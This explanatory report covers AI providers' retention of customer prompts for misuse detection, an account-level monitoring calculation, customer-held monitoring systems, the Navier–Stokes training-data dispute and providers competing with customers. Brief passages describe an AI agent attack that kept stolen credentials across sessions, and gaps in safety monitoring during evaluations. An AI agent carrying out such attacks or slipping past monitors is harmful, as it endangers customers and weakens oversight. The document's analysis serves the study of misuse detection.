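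## Keeping customer data to detect misuse

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider stores almost none of a customer's text, so the customer has less need to trust the provider's promises. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew ZDR for its most capable models, arguing that it couldn't detect some serious misuse without keeping customers' text for a month. Within three months, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced systems meant to detect the same misuse while the customer holds the data.

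### Why checking one request at a time can fail

Suppose a thief steals the law firm's API key and uses it to attack the firm's own network. Each request may look like ordinary technical work from a customer in good standing. The warning sign is that an account previously used only to review contracts is suddenly used to ask about servers, and software can detect that change only if it has some record of earlier requests. According to a summary of Anthropic's August risk report on the security blog rud.is (2026), the company has seen attacks on customers through compromised accounts and keys, and caught several of them only by looking across requests.

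Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave a similar example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question could come from a researcher, but together they may point to an attack.

Combining weak signals from many requests can make misuse much easier to detect. Suppose a classifier gives each request a misuse score, and an attacker's scores are on average half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above everyone else's. A filter that flags 0.13% of ordinary requests would catch only about 0.6% of the attacker's. If the filter instead used each account's average over 100 requests, the standard deviation would shrink by a factor of √100, or 10, so the same gap would be five standard deviations wide. With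 the same false-alarm rate, the filter would catch about 98% of attackers. The gain would be smaller in practice because scores from one account are not independent.

This calculation needs the scores but not the text, and Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even under ZDR. The case for storing text therefore depends on uses that scores can't support. With the text, a provider can search past requests again after it discovers a new kind of attack, and a model can read two conversations together, as in Houze's example. A person can also check whether an alarm was false. Anthropic said one purpose of its new rule was to reduce false positives, according to CMOtech UK.

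There is also public evidence that attacks span sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The case comes from Anthropic's September threat report, which covers cases involving Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models (Anthropic, 2026). The retention rule doesn't apply to those models, so the report is good evidence that such attacks happen, but it doesn't show that ZDR had been hiding them. Anthropic justifies treating the newer models differently by arguing that they could do more damage in the wrong hands.

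### The 30-day rule

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos is available only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* requires all prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. The rule also applies to later models of similar ability, which Anthropic calls Covered Models. There were six Covered Models by November.

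Consumers and most businesses noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their data. The rule affected organisations with ZDR, including those that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They had to turn retention on wherever they wanted to use the new models, but could keep ZDR elsewhere. The law firm's supplier, for example, could have set up one workspace for Fable 5 and left its other work on an older model. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, by the research firm Forrester, called the change a "huge adjustment" for enterprises.

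Anthropic promised not to use the retained data to train new Claude models or for anything unrelated to safety, and it limited who could read the data. By the end of August, it had loosened the wording in its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

| | June wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "trust and safety purposes" | "to support our safety work" |
| When staff may read a conversation | After a flag for potential serious harm, or at the customer's written request | Through a controlled process, "for example" after a flag for potential harm |
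| What Anthropic may keep beyond 30 days | Data in a safety investigation, or data the law requires it to keep | Data its automated systems have flagged, or data the law requires it to keep |
| Copying and export by reviewers | Blocked by the review software | Not mentioned |

Under the June version, staff could read a conversation in only two situations. The later version gives one situation as an example, so there may be others. A false alarm is now enough to keep a contract beyond 30 days, and TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports a two-year limit for flagged content. Both versions restrict access to a small group of approved reviewers and record every access in a log that reviewers can't alter. The new wording gives customers fewer commitments to hold Anthropic to, though it doesn't show that the company's practice changed.

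Microsoft was among the first to object. It restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its legal and compliance teams reviewed the rule, even though it was selling the model to customers. According to Free Press Journal, the block applied to the internal version of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, where staff could still use other Claude models because those had zero data retention.

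Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes other customers' objections. Businesses generally understood the security argument, but if Anthropic held their data, they would have to notify their own customers and update contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. They wanted their own trained staff to review any alert.

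Anthropic had expected resistance. It wrote in its August risk report, which Axios quoted, that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't do the same. Anthropic probably believes its own argument, since it accepted that risk, but this isn't evidence that the rule catches more attacks.

### How customer-held monitoring works

OpenAI announced on 19 August that it would not do the same. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The customer's text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys only the customer controls.

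In the case of the stolen key, OpenAI's software would examine the law firm's recent requests and detect the sudden change. The firm would get the full alert and could look up the requests in its own records. OpenAI would learn only the type of activity and its severity, which it could use to decide whether to restrict the account. If the firm thought OpenAI had made a mistake, it could share the text in an appeal.

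A day later, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff wrote on X that the company had been working on a similar system with more than 100 customers, according to The Stack. Anthropic announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, or EFS. The customer can keep its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this data for signs of stolen credentials or of attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or outputs. The customer's security staff can retrieve it and investigate.

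| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| Who investigates an alert | Approved reviewers at the provider | The customer, though OpenAI sees the category and severity | The customer |
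| Can the provider's staff read the text? | Yes, in limited cases | No, unless the customer shares it | No |

From what is public, EFS is further along than its rival. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. EFS is in public beta for eligible organisations that use Anthropic's platform, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry is due to follow. On Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays in its environment. The 30-day rule still applies to everyone else who uses a Covered Model.

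In August, OpenAI was testing its system with early customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a Bloomberg report that the customers included Microsoft and Databricks, a data company. OpenAI planned to begin a wider rollout and publish a technical paper in September, but it is unclear whether it kept to that timetable.

With either system, the provider can still score each request while answering it and keep account records, as it does under ordinary ZDR. Anthropic hasn't said whether it gets its own copy of a Safety Case or any count of alerts.

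Customers also take on more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to assign staff to review alerts and pay its cloud company for the storage. A large bank already has a security team for this, but a 12-person law firm may have nobody who can tell whether an alert was caused by a stolen key or by a colleague testing new software.

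### What European rules require

The European Union also expects developers to monitor models after release. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security commits them to "post-market monitoring", which means gathering information about a released model's capabilities and effects, and using it to decide whether their risk assessment still holds.

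The Code largely lets companies choose their own methods. Its examples include user feedback, incident reporting channels, bug bounties, watching public forums, and privacy-preserving logging and analysis of metadata. The Code doesn't require a company to keep every prompt for 30 days or any other fixed period.

A developer with EFS or Private Safety Processing could probably meet the monitoring duty, but it would depend more on its customers to report incidents, much as makers of medical devices rely on hospitals to tell them about faults. If the law firm's agent destroyed a client's files, the developer might learn of it only if the firm reported it. A contract could require such reports.

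The Code doesn't override the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and keep no more of it than they need. A company that stores prompts to monitor risk can't assume it may also use the personal data in them to plan products. As The Next Web notes, the GDPR and the rules on health and financial records also make it awkward for European customers to let a provider keep their data.

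### What stored logs can cost

A company can limit the purposes for which it uses customer data, but a court can order it to hand over the data for another purpose. A court ordered OpenAI to do so in the copyright litigation brought by The New York Times, other news organisations and authors.

National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) describes the dispute. The news organisations asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs out of the tens of billions that OpenAI had kept. OpenAI offered 20 million, and they accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the proposal in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

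The judges held that unrelated conversations were relevant too, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the plaintiffs' work in general. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected them well enough. He also noted that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones were tapped.

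According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the order covered a sample of consumer chats from between December 2022 and November 2024, and nothing from business plans or the API. Only the Times' outside lawyers and their technical consultants could read the sample. The case therefore doesn't show that business logs have reached an opponent in court, but the order's reasoning would apply to any stored log relevant to a lawsuit.

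Deleting data quickly reduces this risk. If the law firm sends 1,000 requests a day, a company that keeps them for 30 days holds 30,000 at any one time, while one that keeps them for five years would hold about 1.8 million. However, a court can stop the deletion by ordering a company to preserve evidence.

If the logs move to the customer, the customer has to answer demands for them. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) distinguishes where a mandatory copy is kept from whether one has to exist. Under EFS, the law firm would hold recent logs that it might have chosen ZDR to avoid creating. Someone suing the firm could ask for them, although legal privilege would protect much of what lawyers write for clients. The firm would also have to protect a new store of its most sensitive work from theft.

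### Whether safety needs a central store

Anthropic said in June that detecting these threats required keeping prompts and outputs for a time. EFS is consistent with that claim, because somebody still keeps the text. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia made the same point about OpenAI's system in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), from the Chinese trade site CBINEWS. He said that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores something. But Anthropic evidently no longer thinks it has to keep the text on its own servers or have its own staff read what the software flags, at least for eligible customers.

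Anthropic's interim arrangement further weakens the case for central storage. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successors with ZDR for their own internal business applications until EFS was ready. Anthropic was willing to go without stored text from these customers for weeks or months. It had some reason to consider them safer, since a known bank is unlikely to plan an attack and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement after misuse. But a known bank is also an attractive target for credential theft, one of the threats Anthropic used to justify retention.

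Commercial pressure may explain the change of plan better than any finding about security. According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal saw OpenAI's preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. Neither company has published a comparison of how many attacks central and customer-held monitoring catch. They could run both systems on the same mix of simulated attacks and normal work, then report detections and false alarms. The same test could show whether 30 days of data is better than seven. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular and doesn't disclose how long a window EFS examines.

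Central storage probably keeps an advantage against attacks that involve several customers' accounts and against dishonest customers. A provider with all the text can compare accounts directly, while separate stores would have to share some derived data to reveal the connection. An alert about a stolen key helps the law firm, but if the firm itself is planning an attack, the alert would go to the people planning it. OpenAI's system handles dishonest customers better in principle, because OpenAI receives the category and severity and can act on them. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, but these might not catch a pattern that only appears over time.

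A sensible rule would therefore depend on the customer. A provider has a good case for keeping text from new or unidentified accounts that can use its strongest models. The case is much weaker for an established business that can run its own investigations, as long as the provider receives a minimal signal when something serious happens.

### Checking a purpose limit

Outsiders can't easily check a promise to use data only for safety, partly because "safety" is a loose term. It clearly includes correcting a test for dangerous abilities and excludes copying a customer's method into a product. Using a flagged request to reduce false alarms is somewhere in between, because a model that wrongly refuses fewer requests is also a better product.

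A promise that names a specific act is easier to check, because an auditor can look for a training run but not for a motive. In June, Anthropic ruled out training new Claude models on the retained data, which left open whether it could train classifiers. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't use text under EFS to train either models or classifiers.

Customers can do some of the checking themselves when the data is in their own cloud account. Their access logs should record when the monitoring software reads the data. If the software normally reads the latest hour of traffic but then copies a month of contracts, the customer can ask why. But these logs would not reveal a copy that the provider made while answering the original request, so someone also has to inspect the provider's systems.

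That inspector could begin by comparing a list of every program and employee able to read the safety data with the uses the provider has approved. They could then follow a sample of entries in the access log to see where the results went. They could also plant invented conversations with unique phrases in the safety data and later search the training and evaluation sets for those phrases. A match would be strong evidence of a breach. Compliance would be harder to show this way, because an employee can remember a customer's method and write it down in different words.

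Outside groups already examine OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, and OpenAI could add this check to their work. Its protocols for those groups include a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, and cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest. Providers could apply a similar cooling-off period to their own safety reviewers, so that someone who reads law firms' flagged requests doesn't start designing a legal product a month later.

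## The Navier–Stokes dispute over a customer's sessions

In September 2026, a mathematician who had been putting unpublished work into OpenAI's Codex asked the company whether its newest model had learned from that work. OpenAI gave two different answers on consecutive days.

The mathematician was Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. He had worked on fluid equations for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and both describe the collaboration as personal. They used Claude and Codex throughout, and Buckmaster says all their drafts went into Codex.

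The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. OpenAI proved that under a smooth outside force their solutions can "blow up", meaning that a fluid whose motion starts out smooth reaches infinite speed in a finite time. Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved the same for the Euler equations, a simpler version without viscosity, the internal friction that slows a fluid.

### What happened and when

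Navier–Stokes is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the dates of the company's work, and Willison (2026), in a work of the same title, gives the date of the mathematicians' breakthrough.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their Euler result |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
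| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets its agents to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours |
| 5 September | The agents find a Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof by computer and tells Buckmaster about it in two calls |
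| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their results, with a statement by Buckmaster about the calls |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof and says it "cannot rule out" that data from the pair's usage helped its models |
| 9 September | OpenAI says it is "impossible" that Buckmaster's recent Codex prompts had any influence |

Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data, and added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything" (quoted in Wu, 2026, *"We Don't Train on Your Data" Is a Promise*). He and OpenAI also disagree about whether the company tried to keep Alpöge off a paper because Alpöge works for a rival, but settling that wouldn't show what happened to the drafts.

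On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force, as Terence Tao reported that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. The proof is good evidence that they could go further without OpenAI, but it isn't evidence of how OpenAI trained its model.

### Four ways the work could have reached OpenAI

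The most direct way to use a customer's sessions would be for an employee to open them. OpenAI says its researchers saw none of the pair's work before publication and that "no specific user data was accessed" to solve the problem. Its researcher Noam Brown wrote that nobody looked at the pair's prompts, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Buckmaster has not claimed that anyone did. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports a broader claim by Joseph Perla, who runs the software company TrustedRouter, that all the labs read chats and copy ideas "every day", but the claim comes with no evidence.

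An agent could also have found the sessions by itself. When Buckmaster asked about this on 6 September, OpenAI's staff told him the model did not look up user data. The agents could run code and read a saved copy of the internet, and OpenAI says it isolated and monitored them. The saved copy couldn't have included the pair's papers, because the agents finished two days before the papers came out. Brown said the model had no live web access, but also that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on deployed models, not during evaluations. TNW reports that no monitoring system caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki. But nothing public suggests that these agents reached anyone's sessions.

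Training is the hardest possibility to exclude, because companies can use conversations as practice problems, examples to imitate or ratings. Buckmaster says that on 6 September he asked about training and got no answer. Two days later, OpenAI said it was unlikely but possible that de-identified data had contributed. Wu reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company uses feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex, and that every company with a large language model does the same.

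After reading OpenAI's account, Buckmaster wrote that the company was "openly admitting" to using training data from after his breakthrough. His post is in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, a dated collection of public statements. His conclusion doesn't follow from the account, because a training run that starts on 28 August can use data collected months earlier. But the dates don't rule it out either, and OpenAI says it switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model during the effort. Alpöge congratulated OpenAI for "coming clean", although the account shows only that such training was possible. The economist Kevin Bryan wrote that OpenAI had not trained on the pair's input, but didn't say how he knew.

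If the sessions were in the training data, they might have taught the model the pair's particular construction, or they might, along with thousands of other people's sessions, have made it very slightly better at mathematics. OpenAI's phrase "helped improve our models" could describe either effect.

Whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the sessions depends on the type of account used. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that OpenAI still excluded business and API data from training by default on 26 July, but OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that it may train on data from individual Codex accounts unless the user opts out. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* points out that it is unclear which type Buckmaster had. He says he paid OpenAI out of his research funds, which is compatible with either type.

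The remaining possibility, which OpenAI confirms, is that it simply heard that a result existed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing, "We were curious if ours could do it too." Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. He calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Spending that much on a problem is much easier to justify if someone else has apparently just solved it.

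A rumour can also reveal the method. Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used a smooth external force, because he and Alpöge had quietly chosen that approach and he knew of almost nobody else working on it. OpenAI has a reasonable alternative explanation. It says it gave all four versions of the official problem to different groups of agents, and two of those versions ask for a breakdown and allow a smooth force.

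The rumour was badly garbled. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, found that none of the OpenAI employees spreading it could trace it to anyone outside the company. He later heard that in the original version Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true", the opposite of what OpenAI went on to prove. Someone who heard only that would have learned nothing useful about the method. But Bryan wrote, again without giving a source, that OpenAI had its AI follow a path based partly on rumours of a promising strategy. Such rumours would be a much bigger head start.

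Human prompts are therefore important. Metz reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* that OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between groups of agents. OpenAI says these ideas came from the agents' own intermediate results. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics research, says his team knew too little about fluid dynamics to contribute to the proof. That is probably true of the technical work, but someone with no expertise could still type a prompt such as "try a smooth force".

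Comparing the finished proofs doesn't help much. OpenAI says they differ significantly, and its own Euler result needs no outside force while the pair's does. But Bubeck acknowledged at a press briefing that the Navier–Stokes proof uses a similar method to the pair's, Scientific American reported. When Alpöge began reading it, he thought it looked more like another, unpublished Euler proof of his and Buckmaster's. Resemblance to unpublished work would be more worrying than resemblance to published work, but this was a first impression. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams relied heavily on published papers by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Any resemblance could therefore be innocent, since people who start from the same papers may well end up with similar proofs.

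### "Cannot rule out" and "impossible"

OpenAI's statements of 8 and 9 September cover different things, although the second, given to the New York Times, looks like a retraction of the doubt expressed in the first.

| | 8 September | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose use | Buckmaster's and Alpöge's | Buckmaster's |
| Products | "our products" | Codex |
| Kind of data | "de-identified data derived from their usage" | "prompts" |
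| Period | No limit | "over the last two months" |
| Conclusion | Influence unlikely, but OpenAI "cannot rule out" a contribution | Influence "impossible", "including training" |

Both could be true. The denial reaches back two months from 9 September, to about 9 July, so it covers the breakthrough of 15 August and the drafts that followed. Buckmaster had most reason to worry about this material, and if OpenAI is right, its model can't have learned the finished Euler proof from his prompts. The denial doesn't cover about ten months of earlier work, which included preliminary results and presumably a record of what had failed. It also doesn't cover anything Alpöge typed into his own account, and it is unclear whether "prompts" includes the files that Codex read or the answers it gave.

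theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, asked why the denial stopped at two months and how OpenAI could suddenly be so certain. One possible explanation is that conversations take more than two months to reach a training set. OpenAI could then exclude recent prompts without examining a single one, but the same reasoning would do nothing to exclude prompts from the spring.

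Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, had the same question as Buckmaster. He asked OpenAI whether his private ChatGPT sessions had contributed to a result it announced on 1 August, the first known non-sofic group. Whether such groups exist had been an open problem in algebra. Thom says OpenAI's answer was misleading, and Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts.

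OpenAI did change how it publishes such work. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet’s 3 More Math and Science Results*, reported in October that the company had given three new results to expert "shepherds" to complete. This may prevent some disputes over credit, but it does not change how the company uses customers' data.

### What would settle the question

Buckmaster and Alpöge could supply the easiest facts: which plans they used, whether training was switched on, and whether they ever sent feedback. If neither account was open to training, OpenAI should never have trained on their sessions. Otherwise it was probably free to do so, and the question is whether it did.

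OpenAI would then need to give the date of the newest user data in every stage of the model's training. 28 August alone isn't enough, because the new model may have started from older weights, and any reward model used to score its answers would have its own training data. If the newest conversation across all stages came from before the collaboration began, the model could not have learned anything from the collaboration through training. A cut-off in June would exclude the August proof but not the drafts from the winter.

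Data lineage records, which trace each training example to its source and list every change made along the way, would help more. De-identification makes these records harder to search, since a company that has cut the link between a conversation and an account can't look up Buckmaster's name. This may be why OpenAI was so cautious on 8 September. An examiner could instead search for distinctive formulas and phrases from the dated drafts. Alpöge says the pair made puns such as "smooth criminale" about one of their constructions, and if those puns were in the Codex drafts, a match in the training data would be hard to explain unless it came from those drafts. The search could still miss practice problems that another model had written from a draft, so the records would need to cover derived data too.

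Showing that the sessions had no influence is easier than showing that they had some. If a thorough search of the training data and its lineage finds no trace of them, they are very unlikely to have had an influence through training. If the search finds them, they may still have made no difference. OpenAI could test this by training the same model without the sessions and seeing whether its agents still solved the problem. Each model would need several attempts, because agents don't take the same path every time. Even with three attempts each, two successes against one would prove very little. Those six attempts would cost about $39 million before any training, since the Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion tokens, or $6.5 million at the price Willison used.

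An easier test would use a saved copy of the model from 5 September. The examiner would check whether it assigns much higher probability to sentences from the unpublished drafts than to paraphrases of them. If it does, the model was probably trained on the drafts. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that it wasn't trained on them, because a model can learn from a problem without memorising its wording. A later copy wouldn't work, because it could have been trained on the published papers.

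The agents' logs could show where the idea of a smooth force first came from. Nobody can read 130 billion tokens, but software could find the earliest mention and trace it to an agent, a file or a person's prompt. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, which would be a good start. But the logs can't rule out that the idea came from training, because a model that had already learned it would appear to think of it on its own.

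Someone independent would have to do most of this, because OpenAI can't publish other users' conversations and the mathematicians shouldn't have to give OpenAI more unpublished work so that it can search for copies. Under a confidentiality agreement, an examiner whom both sides accept could see the conversations, the unpublished work and the log of which employees opened the sessions, then publish the method and the answers. The examiner would have to start quickly. If the sessions went through the API, for example, the usual abuse-monitoring logs from August would have expired by the end of September unless OpenAI had a reason to keep them.

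Wu concludes that people should run confidential work on their own computers, and send a cloud model only an abstract version of a question when they need its extra ability. This is good advice for someone about to file a patent, but it would have deprived Buckmaster and Alpöge of much of the help that made their progress possible. Customers who send their drafts can at least keep dated copies, save a record of their plan and settings, and put a few invented phrases in the text that an examiner could search for.

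## Whether providers use what they learn to compete with customers

The supplier of the law firm's contract tool buys its model from a company that could sell a similar tool to the same lawyers. Anthropic began competing with some of its largest customers in February 2025, when it launched Claude Code for the same programmers who were using those customers' Claude-based products. It has since launched products for designers and lawyers. If Anthropic used customers' traffic to choose or build any of these products, those customers were paying a company that used their data to compete with them.

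### Arrow's paradox and Nadella's reversal

The economist Kenneth Arrow described an older version of this problem in 1962. A buyer can't judge the value of information without seeing it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost" (quoted in PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how*, 2026). Suppose the contract tool's supplier offers to sell its review checklist to a legal publisher. The publisher asks to read the checklist first, and after reading it no longer needs to pay. Patents partly solve this by letting an inventor reveal an idea and still charge for its use.

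In "The Reverse Information Paradox", an essay posted on X on 12 July 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that with AI the buyer, rather than the seller, gives knowledge away. To get good contract reviews, a law firm, for example, has to supply its checklist, old contracts and corrections, so it gives the provider knowledge as well as money. Nadella called the traces of this use "exhaust" and said corrections were especially revealing. He also found it ironic that providers train on public data and then restrict customers from training their own models on the outputs.

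The essay explains why customers have to reveal knowledge, but it doesn't show that providers acquire it. Arrow's publisher knows the checklist as soon as someone there has read it, but a model corrected by one customer will make the same mistake for another unless the provider trains it on the correction or an employee reads the correction and acts on it. PPC Land notes that Nadella cites no research measuring how much knowledge passes to providers. He also describes the knowledge at risk in the words of the economist Friedrich Hayek, as knowledge of "time, place, and circumstance". This gives as much reason to doubt Nadella's fear as to share it, because Hayek argued that such knowledge is too local and scattered for a central planner to collect.

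Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella recommends that companies keep their tests, records and adapted models inside a boundary they control, and use software that lets them switch between models. Microsoft would profit if customers took this advice, since it sells products for both purposes, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella said that Microsoft also wanted its own models that businesses could license and keep improving. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, told CNBC that companies were "livid" about losing their intellectual property to AI labs. Palantir sells software meant to let companies use any model without exposing their know-how.

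Microsoft's own products raise the same worry. Its Copilot assistant can access a company's email, files and chats. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which about half of data chiefs had paused or restricted Copilot. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and AI labs have just as strong an interest in denying it.

### The case for replacement, and the replies

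Dinneen and Vagle give a fuller version of the argument. They use the term "replacement through knowledge acquisition" for a provider extracting information from a business customer's use of AI and building a competing product with it. The argument depends on five claims:

1. Customers reveal valuable knowledge when they use a model.
2. The provider can extract that knowledge and use it.
3. Contracts don't fully prevent this.
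4. The provider gains more than it risks in legal costs and lost trust.
5. Customers can't easily leave.

Dinneen and Vagle acknowledge that it is "unclear whether or to what extent" providers are doing this. Their argument is therefore about incentives, which a provider may not act on.

Customers almost certainly reveal valuable knowledge, at least in software, law and finance, where the text they send is close to the product they sell. A steel mill that asks a model to rewrite its emails reveals much less. Dinneen and Vagle add that a provider that combines requests from many employees could learn more than any one of them knows.

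Extracting the knowledge is harder, because people use much of their expertise without writing it down. If a lawyer changes a liability cap from 100% of fees to 150%, the provider can see the new number but not that the client once lost a case over a low cap. A thousand such changes might reveal a pattern, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues judged that fewer than half of the user corrections they studied applied to everyone who might ask the same question.

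Anthropic's experience in law also suggests that general knowledge isn't enough. According to HaystackID, Mark Pike, the company lawyer who leads its legal product, told customers of the first version "don't use it out of the box" because it worked best with their own playbooks (written rules for handling each type of contract). One interviewee in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* thought Anthropic might get 80% of the way to being a proper legal technology company but doubted that anyone serving many professions would get the last 20% right.

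Contracts restrict the use of customers' text more than the promises about training alone suggest, but they protect metadata and derived data much less. Dinneen and Vagle warn that even without these gaps, a provider with enough market power could offer its best model only to customers who let it use their data.

Whether misuse pays depends on the extra gain G, the chance of discovery p and the loss L that would follow discovery. It pays on average if

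$$G > pL$$

Suppose that studying customers' contracts would add $50 million to the sales of a provider's legal product, and that the chance of discovery is 5%. Misuse would then be profitable unless discovery cost the provider more than $1 billion. Damages capped at a year's fees would be far less than that. But if the provider had $20 billion in business sales and lost a tenth of them for a year, it would lose $2 billion. The expected loss would then be $100 million, twice the gain. Lost trust is therefore a much stronger deterrent than the contract, as long as someone might find out. Dinneen and Vagle expect discovery to become harder if models begin to learn continually from conversations, because the provider would no longer need to store a training set that an investigator could search.

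The $50 million includes only the value the private data adds. If a provider could design nearly the same product from public information, it would have little reason to risk using that data.

Customers can leave more easily than people who make this argument assume. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held almost 90% of the business market at the end of 2025, according to figures in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). But OpenAI had held half of it two years earlier, which means many customers had moved. Customers can also run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own computers without sending a provider anything. Nolan reports that open models handle 29% of the traffic through a service run by Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. These models are some months behind the best closed ones, which matters more to a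 coding company than to one that sorts support tickets. Leaving also doesn't erase what the old provider has learned, and all three of the largest providers sell their own applications.

The providers deny any plan to replace their customers. At an investors' event, someone asked Anthropic's head of healthcare, Syed Mohiuddin, why businesses should trust the company not to steal their business, which he called "a fair question". According to Semafor, he said the company was not trying to replace markets and that "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor", two companies that sell coding tools. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether product teams look at customers' data, since a company can use such data without putting its customers out of business.

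### What Anthropic needed to know to enter coding

Anthropic's three best-known moves into its customers' markets differ in what it could have known privately.

| Product | Rivals already on sale | Private information within Anthropic's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, February 2025 | GitHub Copilot, Cursor | Coding traffic and bills, and Cursor's feedback on Claude |
| Legal plugins, February and May 2026 | Harvey, Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis | Legal traffic and bills |
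| Claude Design, April 2026 | Figma, Adobe | Design traffic, and an executive's seat on Figma's board |

Demand for coding tools was publicly visible. Cursor launched its first assistant in 2023 and quickly caught on with professional programmers, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic*. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that it began as an experiment to learn Anthropic's API. An early version told him what music he was listening to. Anthropic had already decided that any product it built should involve coding, partly because this would help it make better coding models. Cherny's tool ran in a terminal, a text window for typing commands, so it didn't copy the form of rival products, which were code editors or additions to them.

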